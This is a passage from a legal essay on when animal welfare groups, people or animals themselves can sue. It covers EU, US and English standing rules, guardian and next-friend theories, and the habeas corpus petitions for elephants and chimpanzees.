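The court rejected a June 2024 application to support the case from foodwatch, a consumer organisation that wanted to show that caged farming concerns everyone in the EU. foodwatch (2025) summarises the decision as allowing only animal welfare organisations to support the case, but the formal reason was that foodwatch's activities were not closely enough related to the subject of the initiative. According to citizens-initiative.eu's *EU Court’s Decision to Limit NGOs in Cage-Free Case Raises Concerns* (2025), the court admitted the three animal groups because they could show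 they were directly involved in the campaign against cages, and considered the interests of consumer organisations too broad. An animal welfare group that had taken no part in the campaign might therefore have failed too.

The court also refused the Association for the European Citizens' Initiative, which works to protect and improve the initiative procedure. The association had helped prepare End the Cage Age since 2016 and had supplied the online system for collecting signatures. The judges held that promoting democracy and strengthening the procedure were not sufficiently connected with the case. That is hard to reconcile with their judgment almost two years later, which rests on citizens' participation and hardly at all on cages. The judgment enforced a duty that the association knew more about than any animal group did.

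The decision does, however, offer animal welfare groups some encouragement. Expertise in animals and a record of campaigning were enough to join this case, although they would not have been enough to start it. Joining lets a group put arguments to the judges, as the three groups did at the hearing, but somebody with standing has to sue first. foodwatch decided not to appeal against its exclusion because an appeal would have delayed the judgment.

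### How far other campaigns could follow

To copy this case, a campaign would need a million signatures and a Commission that promises legislation and then fails to deliver it. Brandt (2026), in *From Petition to Policy*, counts ten successful initiatives in more than a decade and notes continuing doubts about their practical influence. The route is useful for holding the Commission to its plans, but it can't be used against a farm that ignores existing law, which is what harmed the 900 pigs in the German example.

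Some of the rules on keeping pigs come from an EU directive, so the Commission could take Germany to court if German authorities persistently failed to enforce them. A charity with evidence of widespread crowding can complain to the Commission but cannot compel it to sue. In *Star Fruit* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission has discretion over whether to start such proceedings, and that private parties cannot use an action for failure to act to make it do so.

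### The proposal for an "Aarhus Convention" for animals

The Aarhus Convention gave environmental groups their route to internal review. On 1 July 2025, Access to Justice for Animals, a research group whose six members include Aiwanger and Verniers, held a conference in Hamburg to discuss whether animals need a convention of their own. Experts from more than 20 countries attended, according to the Swiss foundation Tier im Recht (TIR, 2025). The foundation's director spoke on a panel about legal and structural obstacles to representing animals.

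The Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, which hosted the conference, announced in *Access to Justice for Animals in Europe* that the event aimed to map the obstacles to bringing animals' cases to court across Europe and to explore whether a convention modelled on Aarhus would be feasible. An expert workshop the next day was meant to develop concrete proposals. The organisers promised to publish the outcome, but no report or draft treaty seems to have appeared by November 2026.

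The model gives a fair idea of what states might have to do. Sharman's *Environmental democracy under pressure* explains that the Aarhus Convention guarantees access to information, public participation and access to justice in environmental matters. For animals, the first guarantee could let a charity see inspection reports and permits for experiments. The second could let it comment before an authority approves a large barn, as recognised organisations already can in Baden-Württemberg.

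The guarantee of access to justice would make the most difference. Under Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention, members of the public who meet whatever criteria national law sets must be able to challenge acts and omissions by public authorities or private persons that breach national environmental law. An equivalent for animals could let a charity in Bavaria challenge the veterinary office over the 900 pigs, and possibly the farmer as well. Much would depend on the criteria, since a state could give standing to only a few large organisations and still claim to comply.

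So far the idea's visible supporters are mainly academics and animal law organisations. The announced conference speakers included Niels Fuglsang, a member of the European Parliament and of its group on animal welfare, and Alice Di Concetto of the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, though speaking there would not mean they endorse a treaty. States, or international organisations such as the EU, would have to conclude the treaty, and no government appears to have offered to propose it.

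Governments that have refused to let associations sue at home have little reason to accept an international duty to allow it. Germany's federal parliament has repeatedly rejected such proposals. A sceptical government could also argue that animal welfare needs no treaty because, unlike pollution, it does not cross borders. But the Aarhus Convention gives people rights in purely local disputes too, and farmers already complain about competition from countries with lower welfare standards, which is a cross-border problem.

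Even an agreed convention might take many years to have much effect. When the compliance committee found in another case that the EU was breaching its duties on access to justice, the EU insisted at the 2021 meeting of the parties on postponing the findings, ClientEarth reports. Belarus left the convention in 2022 after the other parties voted on a decision against it. But the committee's findings did lead the EU to widen internal review in 2021 and, according to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, to reform the rules on state aid decisions in 2025. Animal welfare groups have no comparable body to complain to when a state leaves them without access to a court.

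## Suing over a harm to oneself in the United States and England

An animal charity usually fails in the EU courts because the rule it objects to does not change its own legal position. Federal courts in the United States also require claimants to show a harm of their own, but they accept lesser harms. In 1998 a man who was distressed to see a zoo chimpanzee caged alone won the right to challenge the national rules on keeping primates. In England, a group that asks a court to review a public body's conduct need not show any harm to itself.

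### The three parts of the federal test

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) is the standard account of what a claimant must show to have one:

1. An injury in fact, which is a concrete and personal harm that has already happened or is imminent.
2. Causation, meaning that the harm comes from the conduct the claimant complains of and not from the independent choice of someone outside the case.
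3. Redress, meaning that a victory would probably remedy the harm.

The case concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult before they fund projects that could threaten a protected species. In 1986 the government limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Wildlife groups sued, relying on two members. Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt and hoped to see Nile crocodiles there, and Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to see elephants and leopards. Both said they intended to go back and that American-backed projects threatened the animals. The government's lawyers asked Skilbred when she would return. She said she did not know, because there was a civil war, but that it would not be the following year.

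The court accepted that a wish to watch animals, even purely for pleasure, is an interest that can support a lawsuit. But neither woman had definite plans to return, so neither faced imminent harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that they had not shown enough, though he conceded that it might seem trivial to make them buy airline tickets. Four justices also doubted that a victory would help, because the agencies paying for the projects were not parties to the case and American aid covered less than 10% of the Sri Lankan project.

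### Why distress is not enough

The groups also argued that anyone with an interest in studying or seeing an endangered species should be able to sue over a threat to it anywhere in the world. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, replied that anyone who visited the elephants in the Bronx Zoo could then sue over a project in Sri Lanka. In his view a claimant needs a connection with the animals at risk, and merely caring about elephants is not enough. A person who observes or works with a particular animal clearly suffers a harm if a federal decision threatens it.

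Justice John Paul Stevens thought this too strict. He compared the interest to a family tie, since the death of an absent relative can harm people even if they had no plans to meet. Scalia answered that he could not tell a "genuine" interest from any other and saw no reason to treat animals differently from anything else people sue about. The first objection seems manageable, because courts already judge sincerity in other settings, such as claims of religious belief. The second is harder to answer, because someone who loves old buildings or detests foreign aid may feel just as strongly. If strong feeling were enough for standing, almost anyone could challenge almost any government decision.

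*Lujan* also makes the asymmetry argument part of the test. The court said there is ordinarily little question of standing when the government regulates the claimant, so an American farmer whom an agency ordered to build bigger pens would pass almost automatically. Standing is substantially harder to show when the claimant complains that the government regulates somebody else too loosely, because the harm then depends on what that other person does.

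### The zoo visitor in *Glickman*

In 1985 Congress told the US Department of Agriculture to set minimum requirements for a physical environment that would promote the psychological well-being of primates. The department's rules set a few fixed requirements but otherwise told zoos, dealers and laboratories to write their own plans, as directed by their own vets. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, and several individuals argued that the department had handed its job to the businesses it was supposed to regulate.

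In *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (1998), the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, considered the standing of only one of the plaintiffs. Marc Jurnove had worked and volunteered for animal rescue organisations all his adult life. Between May 1995 and June 1996 he visited a zoo on Long Island at least nine times. He saw Barney, a chimpanzee who could not see or hear any other primates, and a snow macaque kept alone with a swing she did not use. He also saw squirrel monkeys become agitated when the bears in the next pen came near. He complained repeatedly to the Department of Agriculture, whose inspectors visited four times and found the zoo largely in compliance.

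The court went through the three parts of the test in turn:

- **Injury.** Jurnove had seen particular animals with his own eyes, wanted to enjoy watching them in humane conditions, and planned to return within weeks. Other visitors might have felt the same, but that did not count against him. Under the EU's Plaumann test it would have been fatal.
- **Causation.** One objection was that the rules merely permitted the zoo to keep Barney alone and did not require it to. The court held that the right comparison is between what the department did and what, on the claimants' view, the statute obliged it to do. The inspection reports helped Jurnove here, since each finding of compliance was evidence that the rules allowed what had upset him.
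- **Redress.** Under stricter rules, the zoo would have to improve or close. If it closed, the animals might go to a better zoo where he could visit them.

During the hearing someone suggested, half seriously, that a sadist could then sue because zoo animals were living too well. The court answered that the plaintiff's interest must be one the law protects, and the Animal Welfare Act, the federal statute on animals in research and exhibition, protects humane treatment. Jurnove's distress therefore counted partly because Congress had decided that the animals should live decently. The dissenting judges would have recognised an injury only where the government's action left fewer animals to see. The majority found it illogical that people could suffer from the loss of a species but not from the sight of animals in lasting misery, and it seems clearly right on this point.

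Jurnove then lost on the merits. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (2000), the D.C. Circuit found that the rules did contain minimum requirements, for example on cage sizes and restraints. The department had proposed compulsory group housing in 1989 but dropped the proposal after scientists warned of fighting and disease. The judges thought a flexible standard was reasonable because the rules had to cover more than 240 species. They deferred to the department under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, so a similar challenge might have somewhat better prospects today.

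The claimants had also complained that the department failed to enforce its existing rules. That complaint did not reach the appeal court, because the trial judge held that decisions about enforcement are generally unsuitable for judicial review. This would be a serious obstacle in the case of the 900 pigs even if a claimant had standing, since the passer-by's complaint is that an authority did not act.

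### Sheds and laboratories without visitors

If Barney had lived in a locked laboratory, the same rules would have applied, but no visitor could have challenged them. In a 1994 case the appeal court's chief judge, Abner Mikva, wrote that people with an existing interest in the well-being of specific laboratory animals could have standing. The people most likely to have such an interest are the technicians and vets who work there, and *Lujan* expressly mentions those who work with an animal. But they would have to sue over conditions in their own workplace and might lose their jobs. Once they leave, their harm is in the past, and past harm does not entitle them to a court order about the future.

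An undercover investigator has the same problem, and the government would also argue that the investigator chose to suffer the distress. The court in *Glickman* did not decide whether a self-inflicted injury counts. A person who regularly walked past the pigs' pens might have a case similar to Jurnove's if a federal rule permitted the crowding. But the farmer could end the case by putting up a wall, which would remove the person's injury without giving the pigs any more room.

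Campaigners have tried to establish standing without a visitor. PETA argued that it had a constitutional right to listen to a group of macaques, whose sounds and behaviour it treated as communication. According to *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails*, a post by Duane Morris, a law firm that openly criticises such suits, the court rejected the theory as "boundless" because it would allow anyone who claimed an interest in animal sounds and movements to sue.

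Shoppers who buy animal products are also possible plaintiffs. The Animal Legal Defense Fund challenged the department's approval of chicken labels that showed cartoon birds roaming freely, although the real birds spent most of their time indoors. It based its standing on a member, Marie Mastracco, who had bought the chicken for her elderly dog. Duane Morris' *D.C. Circuit Bounces Animal Rights Case on Standing Grounds* reports that the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in August 2024. Mastracco had suffered an injury when she bought the chicken, but the group wanted an order about the future, and she now knew how the birds lived. If she relied on the label again, she would be misleading herself. The reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but it means that a shopper who learns that a label is misleading tends to lose standing to seek an order about the future.

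Federal standing therefore depends on how visible an animal is, which has little to do with how badly it is kept. Zoo visitors can at least complain or stay away, whereas animals in a closed building may be worse off and have nobody with standing to sue.

### Organisations that spend money on the problem

An organisation can sue through a member who has standing, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund tried to do with Mastracco. American lawyers call this associational standing, but unlike the German kind, it requires a member to have suffered a harm. An organisation can also sue by showing an injury of its own. In *Havens Realty* (1982), the Supreme Court let HOME, a group that counselled poorer families about housing, sue on this basis because a property company's false information had directly impaired its counselling.

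Lower courts extended the idea to groups that diverted resources to counter an unlawful practice. In a video shared by One Green Planet, the campaign group Animal Outlook says that if the meat company Tyson harmed animals, the group could sue because it had spent resources opposing the cruelty. This basis for suing was valuable to animal groups because it did not require anyone to have visited the animals, so it worked for closed buildings as well as zoos.

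The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) largely closed this route. Medical associations had challenged the agency's decisions to loosen the rules on mifepristone, a drug used to end pregnancies. They said they had diverted money from other work to studies, petitions and public education. The justices unanimously held that neither the associations' objections nor their spending gave them standing. Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to “Resource Drain” Standing* quotes the Court's statement that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The reasoning is strong, because otherwise a group could challenge any policy it disliked by spending money to oppose it.

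An organisation can still sue in the situation that arose in *Havens*. National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* places the dividing line between interference with an organisation's "core business activities" and advocacy on an issue. An animal sanctuary might hope to qualify, because rescuing animals is its core activity and cruelty gives it more work.

In April 2026 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Farm Sanctuary, Animal Equality and Animal Outlook lacked standing to challenge a 2019 rule that lets slaughterhouse staff sort pigs and remove the unfit ones before a government inspector sees them. National Law Review's *2nd Circuit Finds Animal Groups Lack Standing to Challenge Swine Rule* (2026) reports that the judges classed the groups' costs either as voluntary spending on advocacy or as resources diverted to rescuing pigs. According to Courthouse News, the government had also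 argued that the rule made nothing worse because many plants already sorted their pigs.

The distinction between a counselling service and a sanctuary is defensible, because false information undermined the advice HOME gave, while a sanctuary decides how many pigs to take in. It is still hard on rescue groups, which exist so that such animals aren't turned away.

The older approach had been unpredictable. In December 2023 the U.S. District Court that first heard the pig inspection case accepted the groups' standing but ruled against them on the merits. Nine months earlier, in a case about pigs too weak to stand, the same judge had held that animal groups' spending was voluntary and did not count as an injury, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a legal database. Courts have also applied the 2024 decision to groups that do not work on animal welfare. 600 Camp's *Organizational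 Injury Standing* (2026), a post on a legal blog, describes a ruling that same April in which another appeal court relied on the decision to find that two non-profit legal services groups lacked standing to challenge a Texas immigration law.

An animal group that wants to sue in federal court now generally needs someone like Jurnove. Such a person will be very hard to find for slaughterhouses, which admit no visitors.

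### What a legislature can change

Under the citizen-suit clause in the Endangered Species Act, "any person" may sue over a breach. In *Lujan* the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must still show an injury in fact, because Congress cannot waive a limit that the Constitution places on federal courts. That limit does not bind state courts, so a state legislature has much more freedom to decide who may sue in them.

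The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 19A-2. Purpose* creates a civil remedy for the protection and humane treatment of animals, and lets anyone sue, whether or not they own or keep the animal. The plaintiff can sue the animal's owner or possessor directly, which no German association can do under Germany's state statutes. The court can grant a preliminary injunction and arrange for the animal's care before the full hearing.

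In *Justice for Animals v. Lenoir County SPCA* (2005), an animal rights organisation sued a private agency over how it tested and killed cats that the organisation did not own. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the state's court of appeals sent it back for findings on whether the agency had caused unjustifiable pain, suffering or death, and the state's supreme court upheld that ruling in part. According to case notes on the statute from UniCourt, a legal data company, the legislature wanted the broadest category of persons and organisations to be able to contest cruelty.

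The exceptions exclude much of what the statute would otherwise cover. Those in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 1* include lawful sport, the lawful destruction of animals to protect the public or other animals, and the capture of wild animals for certain seasonal or cultural events. They also include lawful livestock production, food production, biomedical research and veterinary work. Anyone in North Carolina could therefore sue a neighbour who starved a dog. But unless the farm was breaking some other law, a suit over the 900 pigs would probably fail because of these exceptions, whoever brought it.

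Congress can also widen standing to some extent. Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that it can define new injuries if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. The majority also distinguished the unusual case in which Congress pays a cash bounty to a plaintiff who wins a suit against a private party for the government's benefit. On that model, Congress might let anyone sue a laboratory for breaching the Animal Welfare Act and keep part of the penalty. It is much less clear that a bounty could support a suit against the Department of Agriculture.

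### Sufficient interest in England

In judicial review, English courts examine whether a public body has acted lawfully. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, a claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. The Act does not define the phrase, and judges have interpreted it generously. In 1994 they let a campaign group challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, partly because nobody else was likely to do so. If a case concerned animals that nobody visits, the lack of another claimant would therefore help a charity in England, but an American court would treat it as irrelevant.

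The Humane League UK used judicial review to challenge the government's approach to fast-growing chickens, which can reach a slaughter weight of more than two kilograms in five or six weeks. The breeds are said to be prone to leg deformities, organ failure and chronic pain. In *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), the Court of Appeal identified the key issue as the meaning of paragraph 29 of the rules on farmed animals, which allows farmers to keep animals only if they can reasonably expect, from the animals' genes or physical characteristics, that farming will not harm their health or welfare.

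In *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2023), the charity that brought the claim owned no chickens and did not have to produce anyone who had watched them suffer. The RSPCA intervened, and the National Farmers' Union was an interested party but did not appear. The High Court dismissed the claim on the merits in May 2023.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the charity's appeal on 13 December 2024. According to Bates Wells, the law firm that acted for the RSPCA, the judges refused to make a declaration interpreting paragraph 29. But the Jersey Evening Post's *Farming rules prioritise animal welfare over profit, Court of Appeal judge says* (2024) reports that Lord Justice Males said the rules "unequivocally" put health and welfare before profit, while noting that the evidence about the birds was contested. Such disputes are awkward for judicial review because judges in these cases mostly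 decide questions of law and rarely choose between scientific experts.

The Humane League told Poultry News that it had lost on a technicality and that the ruling had opened the way to private prosecutions of poultry producers. The judges' comments may well help a prosecutor explain what the law requires. But a prosecutor would have to prove the contested facts about the birds beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder than anything the charity had to do here.

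A charity with a sufficient interest can get a hearing, but there must still be a legal duty for the court to enforce. If a charity asked an English court to review a council's failure to act over the 900 pigs, it would probably have standing. The council could reply that the Animal Welfare Act gives it the power to prosecute but does not require it to do so.

### Whether courts should police the executive

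Scalia based the requirement of a personal injury mainly on the separation of powers. He argued that courts exist to decide disputes about individual rights, while the public's interest in seeing the law obeyed belongs to Congress and to the President, whom the Constitution charges with taking care "that the Laws be faithfully executed". If Congress could give everyone a right to sue over any breach, unelected judges would become permanent supervisors of the executive and take over the President's duty. Kennedy added that a claimant with a real stake gives the court concrete facts to work with and lets the public know who is using the courts and why.

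Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, replied that shutting out these suits mainly takes power from Congress, because the executive can ignore a duty that Congress writes into a statute if no one is able to sue. The rule also doesn't keep judges out of the executive's business, since a zoo that objects to a strict regulation can ask a court to strike it down. In animal welfare, the people who can still sue are mostly those the law is supposed to restrain. The D.C. Circuit had made a similar point in 1977, in a case about Cape fur seals. It thought it logical to let animal welfare groups enforce a statute meant to protect animals, because animals cannot defend their own interests in court.

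These cases weaken Kennedy's point about concrete facts. Jurnove's visits produced a vivid account of one zoo, but the legal question was whether national rules complied with a statute, and a well-informed organisation could have argued that just as well. The Humane League, a charity, had no injury of its own, but its case was contested just as thoroughly.

The separation-of-powers argument is most convincing when a claimant wants a court to tell an agency which farm to inspect, because no agency can pursue every breach and someone has to set priorities. It is less convincing when Congress has ordered an agency to write a rule and the claimant says the rule falls short, because the judges are then checking the rule against instructions from elected politicians. American law already separately protects agencies' enforcement decisions, as the trial judge's ruling in *Glickman* showed. Courts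 could keep that protection and still let someone who has never encountered a laboratory primate challenge the rules for their care.

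## Naming the animal as the claimant

Marc Jurnove had to show his own distress before an American court would consider how a zoo kept Barney the chimpanzee. A more direct approach would be to make Barney the claimant and let a human act for him. The best-known argument for this approach is in Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which proposed that natural objects such as rivers and forests should have legal rights and sue in their own names through guardians. Stone left animals out but expected readers to see where his reasoning applied to them.

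### Stone's conditions for holding legal rights

Stone, an American law professor, began with a minimum condition. Nothing has a legal right unless a court or other public authority is prepared to review actions that conflict with that right. To be a holder of legal rights, a thing must also meet three further conditions:

- It can start legal proceedings on its own behalf.
- The court takes the injury to it into account when deciding whether to grant a remedy.
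- The remedy benefits it.

Stone compared two imaginary societies that allow slavery. In the first, a master can sue a person who beats his slave and recover the slave's lost market value. In the second, the slave can sue and recover for his own pain. Both societies discourage beatings, but the slave holds rights only in the second.

A polluted stream traditionally met none of the three conditions. Only landowners downstream could sue, the court weighed only their losses, and they kept any damages. Stone imagined a polluter who does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year but costs the landowners only $3,000. If stopping would cost more than $3,000, the polluter can pay the landowners and keep polluting.

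By these conditions, a German association suit comes fairly close to treating animals as holders of rights. If an association in Saarland won an order over the 900 pigs, the court would have considered how the crowding affected them, and the pigs would get the extra room. Only the first condition would be unmet, because the association sues in its own name.

Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who can no longer manage their affairs. An environmental group could apply to become a river's guardian. It could then inspect the river, sue in its name and represent it when officials set pollution standards. An unfavourable judgment would bind the river, so the same campaigners could not form a new group and bring the case again.

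At the time, the US Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club, an environmental group, could challenge a planned Disney resort in a Californian forest. The Court ruled 4–3 against the club later that year. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, cited Stone and would have let the threatened valley sue.

### Whether an animal can be a claimant

When a suit is brought in an animal's name, whether the animal may be a claimant is a separate question from who may act for it. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (Fletcher, 2004), a federal appeal court in California considered only the first question. A lawyer had appointed himself to represent all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. He said a powerful Navy sonar damaged the animals' tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating, and he wanted the government to review the sonar's use in wartime and periods of heightened threat.

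Judge William Fletcher saw no reason why the Constitution, which requires an injury in fact, should prevent Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name. Companies, ships and infants can all be claimants, although none of them can instruct a lawyer as a competent adult would. But standing also requires Congress to have authorised the suit, and it had not done so. The Endangered Species Act lets any "person" sue and defines the word at length without including animals. Fletcher concluded that animals were "the protected rather than the protectors" under the Act.

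The whales' lawyer had relied on a 1988 opinion of the same court, which described an endangered Hawaiian bird as winging its way into court as a plaintiff in its own right. Fletcher dismissed this as a rhetorical flourish. Environmental groups with undisputed standing had sued alongside the bird, so the court had not needed to decide whether the bird could sue alone.

The same court returned to the question in *Naruto v. Slater* (Bea and Smith, 2018). In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in an Indonesian reserve, and a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly used it to photograph himself. Slater published the pictures in a book. PETA and Antje Engelhardt, a researcher who had known Naruto since his birth, sued Slater in Naruto's name for infringing the macaque's copyright.

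Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the majority, thought the whale decision was wrong but had to follow it. Under that decision, Naruto had constitutional standing because the complaint alleged that he had lost money. His claim failed because the Copyright Act does not expressly let animals sue. Bea added that the Act's rules on inheritance by widows and children do not fit animals, which do not marry.

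### PETA as the macaque's next friend

A next friend sues in the name of someone who cannot sue for themselves, usually a child, a prisoner or an adult who lacks mental capacity. American courts ask why the person cannot act alone, and whether the next friend is truly dedicated to that person's interests. Many also require a significant relationship between the two.

PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. Engelhardt had a closer one, but she withdrew after the appeal began. The judges also thought that nobody could be an animal's next friend unless Congress allowed it, so even Engelhardt might have failed.

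The judges were harsher about what PETA did next. After an unpromising hearing, PETA reached a settlement in which Slater agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. PETA then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the lower court's ruling. Bea suspected that PETA wanted to avoid an unfavourable precedent, and wrote that it seemed to be using Naruto as an "unwitting pawn". *Going Bananas Over Standing*, Shu's article for the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, quotes a footnote from Judge Randy Smith's separate concurring opinion. In it, Smith concluded that PETA's real motive was to advance its own interests.

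The criticism is fair on procedure, because PETA gave up Naruto's claim without anyone checking whether that was good for him. But the settlement may have been good for him, since a macaque has no obvious use for a copyright and might well benefit from protection of the forest he lives in.

Smith agreed that the case should fail but thought the court had no power to decide it without a proper next friend. The majority decided it anyway because competent lawyers had argued Naruto's side. Smith objected that a judgment can prevent anyone from bringing the same claim later, so an unsuitable representative could lose an animal's case for good. This danger is real, and the choice of guardian would matter a great deal under Stone's plan to make judgments binding on a river.

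### Elephants and habeas corpus

Habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention, largely avoids the next-friend problem because the law has long let one person apply on behalf of another. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has used it since 2013 for chimpanzees and elephants. It argues that these animals are autonomous beings with a right to liberty.

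The Nonhuman Rights Project's most prominent client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. On 14 June 2022, New York's highest court ruled against her, five to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. She noted that the Project wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary, not set her free, and took this as an implicit admission that Happy had no right to liberty. She also feared that a ruling for Happy would lead to challenges over pets, farm animals and laboratory animals, and thought such a large change should come from the legislature.

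Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that courts had used habeas corpus for enslaved people, wives and children when the law gave them few or no rights. He thought the court should examine whether Happy's confinement was unjust, not whether she was legally a person. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, stressed that captivity at the zoo denied Happy almost everything natural to an elephant's life.

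The majority's point about the sanctuary is weak, since courts have used the same procedure to move children between homes without setting them free. Its worry about consequences is more serious, because a right based on autonomy would not obviously stop at elephants. Even if each case depended on its own evidence, as the dissenters could answer, judges would have to work out the limits one species at a time.

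On 21 January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's statute gives habeas corpus to a "person", and the court held that an elephant is not one, however much people may admire elephants. In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal for a group of chimpanzees at a zoo in the state's Upper Peninsula (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it because of the scientific evidence about what chimpanzees think and feel (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*).

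A Pennsylvania appeal court was even less receptive to the Project's argument in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026). On 5 October three judges rejected a petition on behalf of five elephants without oral argument or recorded dissent. They called the elephants chattels, meaning movable property, and adopted the trial judge's reasoning. Pennsylvania's general definition of "person" includes companies, trusts, estates and "natural persons", and the trial judge read the last term to mean human beings. The appeal court's decision sets no binding precedent.

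That definition shows that a legal person need not be human. It also supports the judges' conclusion that the legislature should decide, because legislatures created most of the other artificial persons on the list. Judges sometimes add that rights come with duties. Smith, for example, asked whether a macaque with a copyright would pay tax on the royalties. Aiwanger traces this idea to contractualist philosophers, who derive moral rules from what rational agents would agree to. But infants have enforceable rights before they can have duties, so a lack of duties alone cannot rule out rights.

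The Project's latest case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants aged 51 and 41 at the Honolulu Zoo. The elephants have spent more than 30 years in an enclosure of about 1.5 acres (Heaton, Lewis and colleagues, *Should Animals Have Human Rights?*, 2026). Hawaii's lower courts rejected the petition. At the appeal on 9 November 2026, the Project asked the state's Supreme Court to order a hearing on whether the elephants should go free (Angarone, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, 2026). The court had not ruled two days later (Ladao, *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, 2026).

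*Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) supports the Project and urges the Hawaiian justices to side with the elephants. In 2018, when he was a judge on New York's highest court, Fahey agreed to refuse an appeal for two chimpanzees but wrote that a chimpanzee is plainly not just a thing.

None of these petitions was an attempt to enforce animal welfare law. The Project did not claim that the Bronx Zoo had broken the rules on keeping elephants, and Happy's case would have been the same if the zoo had followed them all. A victory would therefore do little for the 900 pigs, which need an existing rule enforced against the farmer who is breaking it.

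### Estrellita in Ecuador and the bulls of Tamil Nadu

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to recognise animals' rights. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo, and she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further in principle in January 2022, when it held that wild animals have rights of their own under the constitution's protection of nature. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived for 18 years in the home of a librarian, Ana Beatriz Burbano. Keeping her was illegal, and in 2019 the authorities seized her and put her in a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano applied for habeas corpus and asked for her back. The court found that the authorities had violated Estrellita's rights by seizing her without considering her particular needs, and that taking her from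 the wild had also violated them. The constitution had already settled who could act, because it lets anyone demand that public authorities respect the rights of nature.

India's Supreme Court seemed to go just as far in *Animal Welfare Board of India v. A. Nagaraja* (2014). Two judges banned bullock cart races and jallikattu, a traditional sport in Tamil Nadu in which men try to hold on to a running bull. They interpreted the animal cruelty statute and the constitution together as giving animals a right to live with dignity and without unnecessary suffering, and extended the constitutional protection of life to animals. The claimant was the Animal Welfare Board, a public body, so the court could recognise animals' rights without deciding whether animals can sue.

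Mass protests followed in Tamil Nadu, and in 2017 the state amended the cruelty statute to allow jallikattu under regulation. On 18 May 2023, five judges of the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that amendment and similar ones in two other states. They found no precedent for giving animals fundamental rights and thought it unwise to extend the constitutional protection of life to bulls. *Nagaraja* still matters for interpreting the cruelty statute, but animals' rights in India now depend mainly on legislation.

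### What makes a representative fit

A competent adult can instruct a lawyer and dismiss one who ignores those instructions. Animals have no such control over their representatives, so a court needs other grounds for trusting a representative. It can test whether the representative knows the animal's interests, is independent of whoever owes the duty, and is accountable to someone for mistakes. These three tests address most of the problems in *Naruto*.

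Smith and Stone took nearly opposite views on whether people can know what a nonhuman wants or needs. Smith wrote that humans have a general understanding of what other humans want but no comparable understanding of animals. Stone thought he could tell from dry, yellowing grass that his lawn needed water, and with more confidence than the Attorney General could tell whether "the United States" wanted to appeal. Both have a point, because the difficulty depends on the interest at stake. A vet can tell whether an elephant's joints hurt, but nobody can tell whether a macaque wants a copyright. Welfare law makes the task easier still, because once lawmakers have decided how much room a pig needs, its representative only has to show that the pig has less.

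Knowing a species is also different from knowing an individual. Fern (2026) explains on the Project's website, in *Elephant Cognition Experts Make the Case for Mari and Vaigai's Liberty*, that the group relies on experts in elephant cognition. These experts can describe what elephants generally need, but Mari's keepers, who work for the zoo, probably know best how she might cope with a long journey at 51.

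The second test would stop those keepers from representing her, though not from giving evidence. It would also have excluded Burbano, who knew Estrellita better than anyone but wanted to keep the monkey without any right to do so. Independence from public authorities also matters when they owe the duty or fail to enforce it. Stone compared the Department of the Interior, which already looked after public land, with the Social Security system. He had no reason to doubt that officials were running Social Security for his benefit, but he still wanted to be able to challenge them. An official advocate can pass this test only if the government cannot give them instructions.

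PETA easily passed that test because it had no ties to Slater when it sued him, but it lacked accountability. Stone had foreseen that when no human benefits from a guardian's work, nobody has a personal reason to watch the guardian. He suggested that the Attorney General supervise guardians, as with charitable trusts, and that courts be able to remove them for conflicts of interest. American courts often require a judge to approve settlements made for children, and a similar rule for animals would have addressed PETA's deal more directly.

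Even an honest campaign group can have interests that differ from its client's. Suppose the Honolulu Zoo offered to move Mari and Vaigai to a much larger enclosure with a pool if the Project dropped the case. A representative who cared only about those two elephants might accept, because they are old and the court might rule against them. A group that wants a precedent for every elephant has a reason to refuse. A court could reduce the conflict by appointing a separate lawyer to advise on any offer.

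### The cats of Lenoir County

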